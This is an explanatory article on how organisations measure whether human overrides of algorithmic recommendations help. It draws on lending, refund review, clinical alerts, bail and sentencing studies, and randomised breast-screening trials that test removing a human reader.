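Consumer lenders often record the direction of each override. A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender usually approves applicants above a cutoff and rejects those below it. In a high-side override, a loan officer rejects an applicant who scored above the cutoff, and the lender loses a possible customer. In a low-side override, the officer approves someone who scored below it, and the lender takes on a risky loan.

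The officer also enters a reason code, such as "could not verify income" for a high-side override or "large savings" for a low-side one. Some months later, the lender can check how the low-side loans performed.

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 low-side loans and 120 borrowers (12%) fall seriously behind. The score had predicted 15% for these applicants, while the rate for loans just above the cutoff is 8%. The officers therefore chose better borrowers than the score alone would have led the lender to expect, but their loans still did worse than the ones it normally makes. The reason codes give a more useful result:

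| Reason for approval | Loans | Seriously behind | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large savings | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Recommended by a branch manager | 500 | 90 | 18% |

Borrowers with large savings did much better than predicted, so the lender should consider adding savings to its model. Borrowers whom the managers recommended did no better than the score predicted, so the lender could stop accepting recommendations as a reason to override it.

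In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told US banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and analyse how the overridden decisions perform. According to the guidance, a model often needs revision if its override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve its results. This standard is useful for other AI systems too, because a reviewer who regularly improves the results may know something the AI could learn. The organisation can then improve the AI and measure whether the reviewer still improves the results.

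Tracking works less well for high-side overrides because the lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The log can't show whether these overrides were mistakes, but it can show whether officers use them to reject one group of applicants more often than another with similar scores.

### Finding patterns in the disagreements

A single override rate combines cases, reviewers and periods that may have little in common. In this made-up log, an AI recommends whether a travel company should refund a booking, and a person approves or changes each recommendation.

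| Reason for the refund request | Reviews | Agreement | AI refusals changed to refunds | AI refunds changed to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip cancelled by the company | 6,500 | 99.0% | 30 | 35 |
| Duplicate booking | 3,000 | 97.2% | 44 | 41 |
| Customer's illness | 500 | 70.0% | 144 | 6 |
| **All requests** | **10,000** | **97.0%** | **218** | **82** |

The overall agreement rate is 97%, but illness cases account for half of the overrides and only 5% of the work. If the company removed its reviewers because of the overall rate, about 144 ill customers in the next 10,000 cases would not get refunds that a reviewer would have given them. The company could consider ending review for cancelled trips first, after checking a random sample of the cases where the reviewers and the AI agreed.

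The illness overrides are also one-sided, since 96% of them turn a refusal into a refund. Random mistakes by the AI or the reviewers would probably go in both directions more often. The written policy may forbid these refunds while staff customarily grant them when a customer sends a doctor's letter, in which case the AI is following the written policy correctly. Alternatively, the reviewers may be too generous, or the AI may be unable to read the letters. The company can find out by reading some of the cases, and it must then decide what its policy should be before it can say which decisions were errors.

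An agreement rate based on a small group, such as 20 illness cases, is very rough. A company that divides its log into 50 case types will also find a few with low agreement by chance, so it should confirm any surprising result on new cases.

The lack of a pattern can also be informative. In the study of drug-allergy alerts, staff overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about other reactions. Almost all of the alerts may have been false, whatever the severity, or staff may have stopped distinguishing between them. The override rate would look the same in both cases.

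Override totals can hide differences between reviewers. If five people each handle 100 of the illness cases and each overrides about 30, they probably share an understanding of the policy. If one overrides 90 and the others 15 each, the total is still 150, but the reviewer with 90 overrides is applying a different standard. This comparison is fair only if the reviewers receive similar cases, ideally by random assignment.

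Override rates can be misleading when they're compared without accounting for differences between patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts that warn doctors that a patient's genes affect how the body processes certain common painkillers. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of the alerts and rheumatologists 57%. Across the alerts, doctors overrode 60% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and only about 4% for everyone else. Rheumatologists may therefore override more alerts because they see more patients who already take these drugs, rather than because they ignore genetic advice.

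Workload can also explain differences between reviewers. In the study of kidney alerts, 40 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while the 544 who received 20 or fewer had an average override rate of 70%. Frequent alerts may have worn the first group down. Those prescribers may also have been treating long-term patients whose kidney problems they already knew about, but only a small share of the overrides in that study were appropriate, which is a reason to doubt this explanation.

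An override rate can change over time because the mix of cases changes, even if the AI and the reviewers stay the same. If illness cases in the travel company's log rose from 5% to 10% of the total, overall agreement would drop from 97% to about 95.6%, with no change in the agreement rate for any type of case.

A policy change can have a similar effect. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software. They identified several causes, including the end of universal masking at the hospital around that time. A log should therefore include the dates of policy changes as well as software updates.

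A slow rise in the override rate is harder to explain. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites a study by Topaz and colleagues in which the override rate for drug-allergy alerts was 86.3% and increased over time. Doctors may have grown tired of the alerts, but many alerts concerned minor reactions or only probable matches. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a direct sign of fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may be a duplicate, arrive at the wrong moment or concern an exception the person already knows about.

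Bad alerts and inattentive staff can also occur together. In *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches*, doctors overrode or dismissed 83% of alerts and acted on 11%. Of the 1,355 patients whose records were checked, 46% had no confirmed headache disorder of the relevant kind or were already seeing a neurologist. Poor targeting therefore explains many of the overrides but probably not all, because the other 54% of patients were suitable and doctors acted on only 11% of alerts.

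Managers often take a falling override rate as proof that the AI has improved. Suppose the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, and reviewers catch three quarters of those errors and never override correct advice. The override rate is then 3%, and 1% of cases contain a missed error. A year later, the override rate has dropped to 1%.

| Explanation | AI's error rate | Errors caught | Override rate | Missed errors |
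|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 4% | 75% | 3% | 1% of cases |
| The AI improved | 1.3% | 75% | 1% | 0.3% of cases |
| The reviewers became less careful | 4% | 25% | 1% | 3% of cases |

The same fall in overrides could therefore mean that missed errors had dropped by two thirds or that they had tripled. Approval rates for coding agents and takeovers by drivers of automated cars are ambiguous in the same way.

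Other fields in the log can help show whether overrides fell because the AI improved or because reviewers were fatigued. If overrides dropped on the day a new version of the AI went live and review times stayed the same, the AI probably improved. If overrides declined gradually under one version while reviews became shorter, or fell during each shift and recovered the next morning, fatigue is more likely. Both can happen at once, because a better AI gives reviewers fewer reasons to stay alert. In that case, the organisation should run a blind comparison with the same reviewers on a random sample of current cases. If they still disagree with the AI in 3% of those cases, while the log shows overrides in only 1%, a better AI is unlikely to explain the fall.

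## Studies of whether overrides improve outcomes

An override log records that a reviewer rejected the AI's advice, and an expert can later judge whether the rejection was reasonable. To find out whether the override improved the outcome, researchers have to follow the case and see, for example, whether a new employee stayed in the job or a released defendant committed an offence. Most of these studies come from courts, hiring and child protection, and most of the tools they examine are simple risk scores rather than recent AI systems.

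### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants before trial. A judge releases 900 of them and detains the other 100. Over the following months, 108 of the 900 (12%) commit an offence. No one can observe what the 100 detained defendants would have done if released, so the judge's overrides may have kept all of them from offending, or none. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because they can observe only the outcome of the decision the judge made.

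Researchers can observe what happens when a judge releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, but if the judge detains someone it recommended releasing, they can't observe what that person would have done if released. Lenders similarly can't observe whether the applicants they reject would have repaid their loans.

If the 100 detained defendants had behaved like released defendants with the same risk scores, about 12 would have offended. But the judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness, and the true number could then be much higher. Using the estimate of 12 assumes that the judge knows nothing useful beyond the score, which is the very assumption the study is meant to test.

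In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. Without a correction for the selective labels problem, the raw records were compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges making worse decisions than the algorithm.

Researchers get around this problem by using random or accidental variation. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can use the lenient judges' cases to see what happens when defendants whom stricter judges would detain are released. Researchers can also decide at random which cases come with advice, then compare results with and without it. Occasionally a fault makes a system display wrong advice, and researchers can see whether staff follow it.

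### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. An early version of the study reports that the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations that had the test with those that did not yet have it. The test increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. According to ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, the data covered 300,000 hires.

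Managers could still hire someone the test did not favour. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average. If managers had mostly been using good information that the test lacked, those who overruled it more often should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that firms can improve their hiring by limiting managers' discretion.

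The study compares managers rather than individual overrides, and it did not randomly assign how often each manager overrode the test. A manager who often overrides it may work at a location where the job is less pleasant and people leave sooner. Even if the average result is right, some overrides may have been excellent choices. Time in the job is also an incomplete measure, since a manager may reasonably prefer a fast worker who leaves after a year to a slow one who stays for three.

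### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

Random assignment allows a more direct comparison. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of three judges. Judge C releases everyone, and 150 of them (15%) commit an offence before trial. The three groups differ only by chance, so the other two judges also have about 150 defendants who would offend if released. Judge C's records also show how the algorithm would have done. Of the 800 defendants in C's group whom the algorithm scored as lowest risk, 104 offended.

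Judges A and B each release 800 people:

| Who chooses the 800 to release | Offenders among the 800 | Share of the 800 | Would-be offenders among the 200 detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 96 | 12% | 54 |
| The algorithm | 104 | 13% | 46 |
| A lottery | 120 | 15% | 30 |
| Judge B | 136 | 17% | 14 |

Judge A's overrides improve on the algorithm. Judge B does worse than random selection would, because the 200 people B detains are safer than average. The two judges could still have the same override rate.

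Angelova and colleagues applied this reasoning to 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. A risk report gave each defendant scores from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations: 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence, so the researchers had a clear standard for judging the decisions.

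No judge in the city released everyone, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, drew a line through the 62 points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if the court had released every defendant. They repeated the calculation for defendants below various risk scores to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have achieved at each judge's own release rate. Without matching release rates, a judge who released very few people could appear skilled just for being strict.

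At the same release rates, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The version published in 2025 reports the same split.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than random release. The standard error is 14.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 97%. Their estimate of the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is much more certain, with an interval from about 78% to 100%.

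The misconduct rate covers only released defendants, so it can be misleading when the number released changes. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. Releasing everyone would lower that rate to 14.7% but raise the number who missed court or were arrested again from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 cases. The gain from using the algorithm therefore depends on keeping the release rate the same.

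The method's main weakness is that it relies on extending the line correctly. The researchers tried several other ways of extending it, and in one that went only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were also similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new offences, or the estimated social cost of each type of misconduct, so the judges were probably not just concentrating on the most serious crimes.

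### What the better judges seem to know

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise), so the differences between them reflect skill as well as luck. But skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar risk scores. Former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group, while years of experience made no detectable difference.

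To find out what the skilled judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the information the algorithm also had. The predicted decisions of the two groups would have led to nearly identical misconduct rates. The skilled judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the other judges' were worse. The difference probably came from private information, which the judges had but the algorithm didn't use.

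Both groups of judges could see such facts. The risk report listed the defendant's address, for example, and sometimes a court officer's warning about a threat to a victim. The less skilled judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient than the skilled judges towards defendants with warnings on their reports, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race and other demographic facts.

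The less skilled judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, stricter decisions after such events did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people released.

These comparisons are less certain than the main result. The "skilled" group includes every judge with more than a 10% chance of being better than the algorithm, so some of its members were probably worse. The researchers also inferred the role of private information from what their model couldn't predict. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties that could allow a closer check. Judges there made their first decision from written files, without a hearing, and the trial's researchers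 obtained the police statements and other material the judges had read.

### Showing the advice at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge decided whether to release the defendant without payment or require cash bail. The researchers randomly chose whether the judge would see the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history.

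This design can measure the effect of the advice even though some outcomes stay hidden. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without advice, the judge releases 700 people without payment, of whom 140 offend and 560 don't. In another 1,000 cases with advice, the judge releases 680 without payment, of whom 130 offend and 550 don't. The judge with advice has released ten fewer people who offend and ten fewer who don't. Because both groups started with about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble, ten more of them must have faced bail unnecessarily in the group with advice. The total number of errors is therefore unchanged, and researchers can work this out without knowing how many unnecessary bail decisions there were in either group.

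In 1,891 real cases, the advice increased the judge's agreement with the algorithm by about 5.6 percentage points, which an organisation that tracked only agreement would have seen as progress, but it didn't significantly change the error rate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of the trial that also found little overall effect, although judges who saw the advice were more lenient towards women.

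The trial never let the algorithm decide alone. The algorithm recommended release for some defendants whom the judge required to pay bail, and nobody can know how they would have behaved if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have achieved. Even in the best case, it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The difference in how many offenders each would have released was not statistically significant. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as releasing someone who then offends, the evidence favours the judge. At lower ratios the evidence is inconclusive, and it does not favour the algorithm at any ratio they tested.

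The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it was also harsher than the judge. A newer model might do better, but any model would have the same disadvantage if it saw only those inputs.

These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The analysis also assumes that seeing advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. A judge who learns how the tool works may apply the same reasoning in cases without advice, which would make the advice appear less influential than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the same county to simulate how judges' behaviour can bias estimates from such a trial.

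### Why the two bail studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm would have done worse than the judge. The studies covered different places, tools and people, but their methods of comparison may also explain part of the conflict. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so the algorithm could do better only by ranking defendants more accurately. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm's recommendations without adjustment, including a cutoff that made them harsher than the judge's decisions.

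An algorithm that ranks defendants very well can still make bad decisions if its cutoff is wrong. In the example with three judges, 150 of every 1,000 defendants would offend. An algorithm that ranked them perfectly but detained 400 would detain 250 people who would not have offended. Judge B detains only 186 such people, despite choosing worse than a lottery would.

An organisation that removes its reviewers adopts the AI's cutoff as well as its ranking. If reviewers have been correcting a cutoff that is too strict, their overrides will be mostly in one direction, and changing the cutoff may achieve the same result without human review. Changing the cutoff will not correct errors in how the AI ranks cases.

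The trial also compares a judge who has advice with one who doesn't, which is a narrower test than comparing outcomes with and without a judge. If judges mostly ignore advice, their results will be similar with or without it, however good or bad the advice is. Judges may commonly ignore it, since Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

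### Overrides that serve other aims

A sentencing judge may consider blame as well as the risk of another crime. If a judge gives a young offender a shorter sentence because youth reduces blame, the decision may count as a mistake in a study that measures only new offences.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied courts that had adopted risk scores for sentencing. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But judges also departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggested they had other aims, and the researchers found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. In the 2019 version of the study, judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

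The scores didn't deliver the expected benefits while judges were free to depart from them, but this result doesn't show whether the judges' overrides were good or bad. Removing that freedom could have reduced crime, but it would also have stopped judges from using overrides to pursue their other goals.

Judges may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before they faced a competitive election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.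 Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows one is easier to defend if something goes wrong. Either effect would raise the agreement rate without making the advice or the judge more accurate.

Sometimes the override itself changes the outcome. In Georgia, parole officers can supervise a person more or less closely than a risk score recommends. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 cases with scores near the boundaries between supervision levels. Of the people supervised more closely than recommended, 55% were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% of those supervised as recommended. Using what they describe as random assignment of officers, Assamidanov and Powell conclude that the stricter overrides reduced arrests, while more lenient ones had no significant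 effect.

This working paper is the most favourable evidence for overrides among the court studies, but it doesn't show that the officers chose the right people. Close supervision may reduce arrests for almost anyone, in which case the agency could get the same benefit by lowering the score at which close supervision begins. To show that the officers' judgment was useful, a study would need to compare the people they chose with people randomly assigned the same extra supervision.

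### A fault in a child-welfare tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what happened when a technical fault caused wrong scores to be displayed for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

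The fault worked like errors seeded in real cases, but nobody had planned it, so the concern that reviewers behave differently in a test doesn't apply. The staff may have noticed that a score didn't fit what the caller had said or what the family's records contained.

In this study, a score was wrong if it differed from the one the tool would have displayed without the fault. The result therefore shows that staff resisted some of the fault's effects, but not that they made better decisions than a working tool would have, or that they would notice when the tool's normal prediction was mistaken.

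The finding still matters because a fault can affect many cases at once. A study of outcomes in a year without faults would not measure the protection that staff provide against them. But this protection doesn't always require a person to review every case. A program that recalculated a sample of scores and compared them with the displayed ones could have found this problem sooner and more reliably. An organisation that wants to remove its reviewers should first show that some other check can catch the faults they have caught in the past.

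### Keeping some reviewers or some overrides

The variation between judges in the study of 62 judges suggests keeping overrides for the best reviewers, whereas an organisation that looked only at the average result would end them for everyone. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar contrast in medicine. In one study, most departures from guidelines for a heart condition had no measurable justification. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

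The best reviewers are hard to identify in practice. The 62 judges averaged about 610 cases each, and about 500 of those ended in release. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance alone can move a judge's rate by about three percentage points in either direction, more than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimate the share of good judges but warn that they can't reliably evaluate individual judges. A company with six reviewers and a few hundred known outcomes has even less chance of picking the right one to keep. It also can't rely on override rates instead, because skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates.

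Restricting the reasons for overrides may be more practical. An organisation could allow an override only when the reviewer knows a relevant fact that the AI didn't have, not when the reviewer merely weighs the same facts differently. The bail study gives some support to this rule, since the skilled judges' advantage seemed to come from private information. But the less skilled judges also had private information and used it badly, so the organisation would need to check which facts predict outcomes, as a lender can with its reason codes.

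Once an organization knows which facts are useful, it can give them to the AI, but some, such as how a caller sounded, are hard to record on a form. Cases that depend on these hard-to-record facts are good candidates for continued human review.

Dividing cases between human and AI by risk score may bring only a small gain. Ben-Michael and colleagues used their data to find the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA's advice. The best rule was to show it only for defendants with many risk factors, which lowered the error rate by one percentage point.

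Where mistakes are minor and reversible, an organisation can also create the missing outcomes itself by assigning cases to reviewers at random and letting the AI's decision stand in a small random share of overrides. A lender could approve one in 20 of the applicants whom its officers reject despite a passing score, then see how many repay. After 1,000 such overrides, it would have only 50 outcomes, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. A court can't reasonably release people whom a judge considers dangerous just to learn what they do, so it has to rely on existing differences between its judges.

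## Trials that remove a human reader

In medical screening, unlike in bail courts, researchers can randomly assign some patients to a process with a human checkpoint and others to a process without it, then compare the two groups' outcomes. They don't have to estimate the AI's error rate, the catch rate and the share of wrong overrides separately, because the difference in outcomes combines them. The difference also includes effects that a blind comparison can't measure, such as the remaining staff reading more or less carefully when they know that no colleague will check the same case.

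Follow-up can also reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time. If a breast-screening programme misses a tumour, the woman will often develop symptoms and see a doctor, and a cancer registry will record the diagnosis. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screening rounds an interval cancer. Counting interval cancers greatly reduces the selective labels problem, but it takes years.

### How much worse still counts as "no worse"

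A trial can't prove that two processes perform exactly equally well, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. Researchers who want to remove a reader therefore usually run a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, they set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance they will accept as "no worse". The new process passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in performance rules out a loss as large as the margin.

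Suppose the margin is 20% more harm. A process that appears to cause 5% more harm passes if its interval runs from 8% less to 19% more, but one that appears to cause 2% less harm fails if its interval runs from 25% less to 28% more.

The margin is a judgment about acceptable harm, and researchers justify it in different ways. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD accepted up to 15% fewer detected cancers. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) based this limit on an earlier finding that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. Patients already face that much variation depending on who reads their images, but a 15% loss for everyone would still be serious, equal to about 37 of the 250 cancers that two radiologists found in the trial.

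A small margin on a rare harm requires a very large trial. In MASAI, another Swedish trial, women whose mammograms two radiologists had read developed 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000. The margin was a 20% increase, or about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. If the old and new processes are really equal, the number of women needed for an 80% chance of passing can be worked out in three steps:

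1. The uncertainty in the ratio of the two groups' harm rates depends on the number of harmful events, not the number of cases. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error is about √(2/*E*), where *E* is the number of events in each group.
2. The margin must be about 2.8 standard errors away from equality (1.96 for the confidence interval and 0.84 for the 80% chance). So *E* = 2 × (2.8 / ln 1.2)², or about 472 interval cancers per group.
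3. At 1.76 per 1,000, that takes about 268,000 women per group, or roughly 540,000 in total.

The same calculation works for any rare harm:

| Largest acceptable increase in harm | Harmful events needed per group | Cases per group if harm occurs in 1 in 100 | Cases per group if harm occurs in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| 20% | 472 | 47,000 | 472,000 |
| 10% | 1,726 | 173,000 | 1.7 million |

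Halving the margin from 20% to 10% nearly quadruples the size of the trial. A travel company that makes a harmful refund error in 1% of cases could run a trial with a 50% margin in a few months, if it can find out which decisions were wrong. It could not show in that time that a disaster that occurs in one of every 100,000 cases would stay that rare without reviewers.

Passing several trials in a row can also hide a large decline in detection. If an organisation replaces its process three times, and each version detects 15% less than the one before, the last version will detect 39% less than the original. Trials should therefore compare each new version with the original standard as well as with its predecessor.

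### MASAI: one reader for most women

Two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* found too little evidence to tell whether an older type of detection software could replace the second radiologist without reducing accuracy.

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, on higher-risk images, display marks around suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

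Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe a planned safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled. AI-supported screening had to detect more than three cancers per 1,000 women, and it detected 6.1. Double reading detected 5.1, so the check could have caught only a severe failure, in which AI-supported screening detected at least about 41% fewer cancers than double reading.

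*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload for the whole trial. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues), reports interval cancers, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

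| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because the confidence interval excluded a 20% increase, the trial met its non-inferiority standard.

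The trial narrowly met the standard. By the usual formula for confidence intervals, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit from 18% to about 21%, and the trial would have failed. If the two processes were truly equal, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of passing. The planners may have expected AI to help, or interval cancers to be more common. Ecancer reports the 12% difference as a reduction, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that it was not statistically significant.

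The 76 extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. If all of them would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer. Many of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues emphasise that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that the AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into nearby tissue. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. Later screening rounds should show how much the earlier detection helped.

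MASAI removed the second reader from most cases and gave the remaining radiologists the AI's scores and marks. The designers hoped the scores would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk images and more alert on high-risk ones. They were deliberately using the same influence that causes automation bias when the AI is wrong. Because the trial tested both changes together, it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores and marks, or whether removing the second reader would be safe without them. Radiologists also rejected much of the AI's advice, recalling only 38.9% of the women it placed in the top 1% of risk.

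### ScreenTrustCAD: replacing the second reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI independently read mammograms from 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged an image, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Dembrower and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if only some of the three had made the first assessment.

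| First assessment by | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

This paired design needs far fewer women than a trial with two separate groups, because every arrangement is tested on the same cancers. Only the cancers that one arrangement finds and the other misses affect the comparison. Replacing the second radiologist with AI would have found 19 cancers that neither radiologist flagged and missed 8 that only the second radiologist flagged. The net gain of 11 cancers was a 4% increase (confidence interval 0% to 9%).

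AI alone would have found four fewer cancers than two radiologists. It would have missed 23 that at least one radiologist flagged and found the 19 that both missed. Its detection rate was 2% lower, with a confidence interval from 7% lower to 4% higher, so it met the 15% noninferiority margin but would have failed a 5% one.

AI alone would also have avoided 764 unnecessary recalls. Under the formula for the value of the checkpoint, keeping two radiologists for the first assessment would reduce harm only if a missed cancer did more than 191 times the harm of an unnecessary recall, even before counting the cost of their time. If AI alone finds 7% fewer cancers, the lower limit of the interval, the threshold drops to about 44. A missed cancer could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary recall, so the result doesn't settle whether the first human assessment is worth keeping.

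In the "AI alone" arrangement, two radiologists still decided whether to recall each woman the AI flagged. The arrangement would have removed human reading for about 94% of women but kept human review for nearly all of those the AI rated as suspicious.

The paired design also rules out comparing interval cancers between the arrangements, because every woman had the benefit of all three readers. Nor could the study show how a radiologist reads when there is no second radiologist. MASAI could address both questions for its own process, because it gave most women in one group a single human reader.

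### PRAIM and other observational studies

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on Germany's PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women in routine screening. Radiologists chose whether to use software that labelled some mammograms as normal and warned them if they dismissed a highly suspicious one. They detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it.

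Observational studies can cover many clinics under ordinary conditions. But if radiologists open the software more often for images that already look suspicious, the AI group will contain more cancers even if the software does nothing. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences that the researchers recorded, but randomisation is needed to balance the rest. PRAIM also kept two human readers, so it is evidence that AI can help radiologists and only indirect evidence about removing one. The British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, has a similar limit because it added AI as an extra check on two human readers.

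Studies of stored mammograms can estimate the effect of removing a reader, but their results differ. In an Australian study, *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, replacing one radiologist with AI would have cut total readings by 41.4% and slightly lowered cancer detection. A British study of Google's system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the same change and found 32% less reading time and 17.7% higher detection. The studies differed in their software, the women screened and the rules for settling disagreements, so neither result necessarily holds elsewhere.

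A trial under way in Britain may give a much more precise answer. It will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites and test AI as a replacement for the second reader, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). If the trial divides the women equally and interval cancers are at least as common as in MASAI, it will be large enough for a 20% margin, which requires about 540,000 women.

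### Mammograms that no person reads

A Spanish study of 31,301 women, published in March 2026, went further and let the AI clear low-risk mammograms without any human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 48 to 55 per 1,000, so about six of every seven extra recalls were false alarms.

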